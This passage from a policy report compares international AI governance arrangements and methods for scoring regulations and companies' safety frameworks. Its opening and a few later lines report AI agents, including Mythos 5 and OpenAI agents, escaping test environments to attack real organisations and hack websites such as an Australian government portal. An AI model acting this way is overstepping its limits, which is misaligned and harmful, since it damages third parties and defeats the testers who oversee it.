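Reporting duties on developers also do not cover the organisations that run tests for them or for governments. Irregular ran the environment in Anthropic's three July cases, and AISI ran its own. By 24 July, Anthropic had found Mythos 5's attack through the software package and stopped its own cyber tests. AISI's agents began attacking real people and organisations on 25 July, most of them using Mythos 5 with internet access turned on. Anthropic says publicly that it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, but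 its account does not mention AISI.

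## Cooperation between governments

OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Governments have no working international procedure for warning each other when a model made in one country attacks systems in another. They have many forums for discussion, but the only international body that tests models does not include China.

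| Link | Which of the four take part | Is it binding? | Main result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | EU, US, UK | No | Joint tests and advice on methods |
| AI summits since 2023 | All four at the first | No | Declarations |
| Seoul commitments | Companies, including Chinese ones | No | Safety frameworks |
| G7 reporting framework | EU, US, UK | No | Companies' reports on their own practices |
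| Council of Europe convention | EU, US and UK signed | On states that ratify it | A treaty on AI and human rights |
| UN panel and dialogue | All four, the EU mainly through its members | No | A preliminary report and a first meeting |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | US, China | No known binding text | Talks, but no channel known to be working |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Founding agreement between members | The agreement itself |
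| Technology Stability Board | None yet | Only a proposal | None |

### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in late 2024. AISI lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. NIST reported that members used the meeting to announce a common mission, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and the results of their first joint test. They ran another joint exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025, and published their points of agreement on automated evaluations in February 2026.

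In a joint test, several institutes examine the same model and compare their scores. If the scores differ, the testers' methods are probably the cause. This can happen easily. In AISI's own work, raising the cap on an agent's computation changed its measured ability. Until institutes find and remove such differences in method, no government can safely rely on another's result.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name is accurate, because the members compare ways of measuring models and leave each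 government to decide which risks to accept.

Membership of the network does not oblige a country to share a model or a finding. AISI's membership did not protect it when the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from it. Export controls could also force a developer to get a licence before foreign testers examine its model. China's testing bodies are outside the network. British and American testers could still assess the open-weight Kimi K3, but they could not assess a closed Chinese model in the same way.

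### Summits and company promises

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed its declaration along with the EU. They agreed that frontier models could cause serious harm but took on no specific duties.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 had a more practical result. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set their own thresholds for when a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI was among the signatories.

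California, New York and Illinois have since made the promise to publish a safety framework a legal requirement, but their laws leave out the hardest part of the promise, the commitment not to develop a model that is too dangerous.

France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted one in New Delhi a year later. The name changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit and then to AI Impact Summit as the hosts gave more attention to economic growth and access to AI. The United States and the UK refused to sign the Paris declaration. Neither summit imposed binding duties on frontier developers.

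### A questionnaire, a treaty and a scientific panel

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the reporting framework for the code. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported and the OECD does not test the models. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

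The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a legally binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the UK and the United States signed it in September 2024, but it binds only those that ratify it. It mainly covers rights such as privacy and equal treatment. It excludes national security activities and lets each state choose how to apply its principles to private companies, so a state could ratify it and still impose few new duties on frontier developers.

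In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first dialogue in Geneva, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel's findings are not binding, but they can give countries without a testing institute an independent account of the evidence. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* notes that China prefers to work through the UN, where it stresses fair access to technology and support for developing countries.

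### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York. They discussed a way for each country to notify the other of serious AI incidents, according to *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), an Indonesian report based on the South China Morning Post. Five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, which journalists called a hotline.

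Beijing's announcement the next day was almost identical in the passages quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), though the White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" and the Chinese government used "AI". Neither text defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in comments to AFP whether the term covered a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

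Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. On his return, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The agreement does not bind either army, nobody has a way to verify compliance, and the public has only Bessent's account of it.

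Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. As far as is publicly known, neither government had announced a result by early December.

A working channel would be useful even between rival governments. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. But officials can share only what they know, and no US federal law requires a developer to report a model's escape. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, Beijing might learn that an American model was responsible before Washington did.

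### The organisation in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. China had proposed the organization a year earlier. The news site Arab48 counted ten African and twelve Asian founders and named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the rest. The published lists do not include the United States, the UK or any EU country.

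Xi presented the organisation as a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founding agreement commits it to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI.

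Membership of the organisation gives many governments without frontier developers a say that the G7 does not offer them. The organisation could also spread Chinese standards and tools among its members. Public accounts do not mention powers to test models or inspect companies. China is the only founder that is home to leading frontier developers, so to affect the most capable models the organisation would have to bind Chinese companies, which Beijing can already do alone.

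### Proposals for a global body

In September the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the body would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

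The Financial Stability Board can leave bank inspections to national supervisors, who have legal powers. An AI board would need staff, computing power and a right of access to test models itself. If it left testing to its members, it would depend on countries such as the UK, where testers have no right of access.

On 22 September Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the UN. They proposed exploring a new global body that would set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models reach certain levels of capability (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The same day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

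The EU renewed its push for a global pact after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the UN. A friendlier Congress could pass domestic rules that fit with Europe's, but it cannot negotiate a treaty in the president's place, and Trump stays in office until January 2029.

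In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. On 3 December Solomon called the Canadian proposal for a global safety board urgent, but when reporters asked whether the board would definitely be created, he said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

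### What cooperation would have to deliver

Sharing test results would spare governments from repeating one another's work and help those that cannot test closed models themselves. AISI and CAISI have already assessed several models together, and AISI publishes findings that any government can read. But no agreement guarantees that results will be shared, CAISI has stopped publishing its model assessments, and nothing suggests that China exchanges unpublished assessments with the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

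Mutual acceptance would go further, because a regulator would treat an evaluation done abroad as meeting its own requirement and the developer would not have to repeat it. None of the four regimes accepts another's safety evaluation of a frontier model. Politics is one obstacle, and another is that the tests measure different things. The AI Office could not use a pass in China's content tests to judge whether a model can break into a network, and a European cyber evaluation would not satisfy the CAC.

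The four governments would first have to agree on what a developer must test for. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin in November that the US–China dialogue should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system. Cyberattacks and biological weapons would be the easiest risks to start with, since both governments fear them and neither would have to accept the other's rules on speech.

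Prompt cross-border notice of incidents has the most obvious benefit, because it lets the country under attack fix the vulnerability. The US–China channel would provide such notice if the two governments put it into operation. The network of institutes exists to improve measurement, so warnings are outside its stated purpose. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so most governments would have little to pass on.

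### A treaty or national commitments first

The main argument for waiting for a treaty is that a country slowing its own developers may only hand the lead to another. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put America in "a deep second position". He also said China had no guardrails, which is wrong, as its filing system shows. But Chinese rules do little to limit dangerous capabilities, so the worry about competition has some basis. A treaty could place the same limits on everyone and stop companies from moving risky work to the most lenient country. It could also guarantee access for foreign testers, so AISI would no longer depend on the White House's goodwill.

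Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Officials would also need a way to check compliance with a treaty, and monitoring chips has become less effective as companies train strong models with less computation.

Supporters of starting with national commitments can answer that a treaty needs national institutions to carry it out. A government that cannot inspect its own developers cannot assure other governments about them. Most leading developers are American, so US rules alone would cover much of the frontier. The Trump administration took a version of this approach in its September accord, but other governments have no reason to rely on company promises that Washington cannot enforce. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that month to "a few companies in Silicon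 Valley setting the bar". Cohere competes with those companies, but the accord does let each company set its own standards.

The strength of the competition argument depends on what a government asks of its developers. A six-month pause could erase most of American companies' estimated lead over China, so few governments would order one without a matching promise from Beijing. Reporting a model's escape within three days, or letting official testers examine a model while its developer prepares the release, delays developers very little. Governments can impose these duties now, which would give them information to exchange once they can negotiate a treaty.

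## How regimes are compared, and what the evidence can show

A government deciding which duties to impose would want to know whether those duties have worked elsewhere. Researchers have compared the legal texts closely and graded companies' promises, but they have much less evidence on whether any law changed what a developer did.

### Comparing the texts

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier models: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine include four duties for developers, which are to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce those risks.

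The nine differ in what these duties cover. CSIS found that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. Even where two texts share a duty, the details can differ greatly. The EU's code sets four deadlines for reporting an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A comparison that recorded only whether each text requires incident reporting would leave out these details.

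The rules also differ on outside evaluation. Illinois requires it, but California and New York do not. The EU's code requires it of signatories unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts.

CSIS calls the four shared duties an "emerging global baseline", but its sample contains no British or Chinese law, and only three of the six state bills have become law. CSIS also traces the agreement among the texts to a small group of people. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, backed California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group on the code and co-wrote the report that preceded California's SB 53. Largely the same companies commented on every text. Because the nine texts had overlapping contributors, their agreement is weaker evidence that these are the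 right duties than agreement among nine separate inquiries would be.

Broader comparisons sort whole jurisdictions into types. Xiaotong Sun, writing for the University of Turku, starts from legal scholar Anu Bradford's scheme, which classes the United States as market-driven, the EU as rights-oriented and China as state-led. Sun also cites Wenlong Li's criticism that such types miss the gap between formal texts and enforcement. The events of 2026 support Li, since the US government, which Bradford's scheme classes as market-driven, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off every foreign user of two models.

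Some studies put numbers or grades on these differences. In the dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) counted how often policy documents from 2017 to 2024 mention certain themes, and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of China's mentions of regulatory approaches. These counts measure emphasis, and a government can mention legislation often without passing any. The American documents included a White House order on AI that Trump had revoked before Du finished in March 2025.

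Sharma, Koysev and colleagues (2026) rated enforcement "Strong" in the EU and China and "Moderate" in the United States in *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases*. They examined rehabilitation robots, automated debt collection and the allocation of computing time, so their ratings don't cover frontier models. They concede that their enforcement data, especially for China, came from secondary sources. They also wrote before August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers over model providers. The ranking for frontier models has so far been different, since California has filed the only known government lawsuit over the test escapes.

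### A score for a whole country

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a more careful method for eight jurisdictions: the four in this report plus India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Evaluators first fix a cut-off date and list every official document they will count. They then apply 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. Each criterion has smaller questions, which they score as 1 (no provision), 2 (vague), 3 (partial), 4 (clear) or 5 (fully specified).

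If the search cannot settle whether a provision exists, the evaluator marks the question "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1. The question's weight then passes to the others in its group, and the result includes the share of questions that were scored. The White House's unpublished framework for testing models would be a natural candidate for this mark, because outsiders know that it exists but not most of what it contains.

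The total is a weighted average of weighted averages:

$$S = \sum_{c} w_c \sum_{j} w_{j|c} \sum_{k} w_{k|cj}\, s_{cjk}$$

Here s is the score on a single question, and the three w's are the weights of the question, its criterion and its category. By default each category counts for 20%, and the weights within it are equal.

Equal weighting can give very little weight to the question a reader cares about most. Legal force is one of at least four questions under "enforceability", which is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for at most 0.20 × 1/6 × 1/4, or about 0.8%, of the total. Prabhakar and colleagues scored the EU and South Korea 5 on legal force for their AI statutes and Singapore 2 for its voluntary guidance, considering only those instruments. That three-point gap would change the overall score by at most 0.025 on a five-point scale.

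Those three scores illustrate the method, and the paper does not give a full score for any country. It advises comparing the categories before the totals. It also states that the framework does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes, and concedes that the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Any average still treats the steps as equal.

### How weights reverse a ranking

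The scores below are invented, and the four regimes do not stand for the real ones. Each regime has separate scores from 1 to 5 for binding force, evaluation and enforcement. The last three columns give the totals under different weights, listed in the order binding force, evaluation, enforcement.

| Invented regime | Binding force | Evaluation | Enforcement | Equal weights | 50/20/30 | 20/60/20 |
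|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

With half the weight on binding force, regime A scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.9 and comes first. If evaluation carries 60% and binding force and enforcement split the rest equally, A scores 2.4 and comes last. The whole order reverses, although each regime's scores on the three criteria stay the same. With the same equal split, A and D tie when evaluation carries about 47%, and reasonable people could easily disagree about whether it deserves more or less than that.

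Missing evidence can also change a regime's ranking. Suppose officials in regime A keep their enforcement secret. With equal weights, A averages 3.00, level with B, if the evaluator leaves out the enforcement score, but 2.33, level with D, if the evaluator scores enforcement as 1.

Prabhakar and colleagues therefore require evaluators to declare and justify any special weights before scoring, and to publish the default result as well. They also want at least two people to score the same documents separately and report how far they agreed before discussing their differences.

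### Grading companies' promises

Other researchers study the companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from leaving out measures that at least one rival had already promised.

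The study rates what companies wrote. All six authors did the work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that helped organise the letter urging the Commission to enforce the AI Act firmly, but they published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores. They found that companies qualified important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company kept a promise worded that way, which was also the problem in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

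Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The share of important changes for which the answer is no is the "silent revision rate":

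- on the strict measure it was 64%, which counts a change as silent if the company mentioned only the general area;
- on the lenient measure it was 30%, which counts only the changes that the company did not mention at all.

Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their accounts of the revisions, companies left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison of every revision of its main policy since version 2.2.

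Some of Zhu's choices raise the numbers. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counts as weakened, and splitting one commitment into three raises the silent rate when a company describes its changes only in general terms. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu checked about a third of the rows, and no other person coded them independently. Even so, by the lenient figure, companies gave readers no hint of nearly a third of the important changes.

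California's law makes developers justify a material change, and signatories of the EU's code must send the AI Office each update, but neither requires a list of what changed. Zhu proposes requiring one, which would take a company very little work because it already has both versions of the text.

### Grading companies' practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what AI companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. Each company's overall score is the average of its grades in six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

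| Company | Home | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK, American-owned | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | No |
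| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The table ranks companies, not governments, although the institute remarks on the contrast between the EU's strict law and Mistral's last place. The AI Act applies to all nine companies if they offer their models in Europe, and at the time nobody could yet punish them for breaking its rules on models. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice and came last, while Meta refused and came fourth. Anthropic and xAI are both American but finished two points apart.

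The four companies that did not answer the survey also have the four lowest scores. They may have worse practices, or they may only publish less. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell which is true and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It lets each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot test whether different weights would change the ranking.

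Transparency indices have a similar difficulty. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. But according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, so the two years' scores do not measure quite the same thing. The breakdown in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also suggests that scores depend a good deal on who a company's customers are. On questions about how they built their models, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the nine that serve consumers or both groups. Someone comparing countries could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the law.

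### Did companies keep their word?

The eight voluntary commitments that President Biden's White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023 have received the most systematic check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

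A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, so the 17% is a poor guide to how secure the weights are. The better scores may not reflect the promises, because companies may have tested their models or paid people to find flaws before they promised anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did to meet a promise, for instance six months after making it, partly to show whether the promise changed anything.

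The best evidence on binding rules concerns the EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty began and seven months before the Commission could penalise breaches. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, including Hugging Face and a Swiss public project, as well as a Microsoft document that resembled one. The Swiss summary scored 93% for transparency on 242 detailed checks, and Microsoft's document scored 33%.

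Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. The Act does not specify a single place for publication, so a search can miss some summaries. But the large providers had released updated models after the duty began. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rule required, while small organisations with far fewer lawyers had already published summaries using the AI Office's template.

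The AI Office's requests of August 2026 provide a rough test of the effect of enforcement. If the missing summaries appear within months of the requests, after a year in which the duty alone did not produce them, enforcement will be the most likely reason. Repeating the search now would show whether they have appeared.

Nobody has published a comparable check of the EU's safety duties, or of whether signatories follow the code's safety chapter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that outside assessments of developers' compliance with their own frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. METR's reviews of Anthropic go deeper than any index, but they cover only one company, which chose to admit the reviewers.

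### Common errors and the data that would fix them

The most common mistake is to compare one country's written rules with another's practice. China's regulator reports thousands of takedowns and the EU's AI Office publishes almost nothing, so a count of enforcement actions makes China look far stricter, although hardly any of the takedowns concerned severe risks. A ranking by statute would favour the EU. A fair comparison needs each government to report how many developers its officials questioned, tested or inspected, on which duty, and with what result. The AI Office could release such counts without naming companies.

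Leaving out the American states distorts the comparison just as much. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude them by default, although an evaluator can declare a wider scope. For frontier AI, that default would remove every binding duty that American legislators have written specifically for frontier developers. Treating California's law as national would also be wrong, because a federal statute could override it. The simplest remedy is to score the United States twice, with and without the states, using a dated list of the state laws in force.

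Relying on drafts causes smaller errors that are easier to avoid. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, set its highest fine at 6% of worldwide turnover, whereas the adopted Act caps fines on model providers at 3%. CSIS may have misstated the Illinois deadline for incident reports for a similar reason, since its analysis ends in June 2026, before the governor signed the law. Only the current official text, with the date each duty starts, settles such points.

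The absence of fines is also ambiguous, since it could mean that every developer obeyed the law or that nobody checked. If 30% of developers break a rule and officials inspect two chosen at random, the chance that they find no breach is about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. In the EU, more than 30 companies had apparently failed to publish a training summary by August, and the Commission has announced no fine. Breach figures are useful only alongside the number of inspections and how officials chose whom to inspect, because otherwise a government that checks more thoroughly will appear to have less compliant companies.

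### What would have happened anyway

The hardest error to correct is crediting a law with what companies were already doing. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and more developers followed after the Seoul summit of May 2024, long before SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory in California. SB 53 therefore cannot be credited with creating these frameworks, though it may stop a company from withdrawing one.

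There are some signs that the laws influenced companies. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Zhu found that Anthropic, in a separate compliance document, promises to justify any material change within 30 days, in wording almost identical to California's statute. But Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of that document, so readers cannot check its list of changes. In the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and no US or European law prevented this. The laws may have led to longer documents with fewer firm commitments, or competition between the companies may have weakened the commitments regardless of the laws.

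Separating these explanations requires a comparison group, usually similar companies in a country without the law. No such group exists here, because the leading developers sell the same models nearly everywhere and the AI Act applies to them wherever they are based. Researchers could instead record what each developer does now and check again after New York's duties start in January 2027 and Illinois's audits start in 2028, though other things will change in the meantime.

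Comparing developers just above a compute threshold with those just below it might be more revealing, since the two groups should be similar apart from their legal duties. Researchers would need to know how much computation went into each model, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that developers are most secretive about this and their training data. The list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish would at least identify those subject to the stricter European duties.
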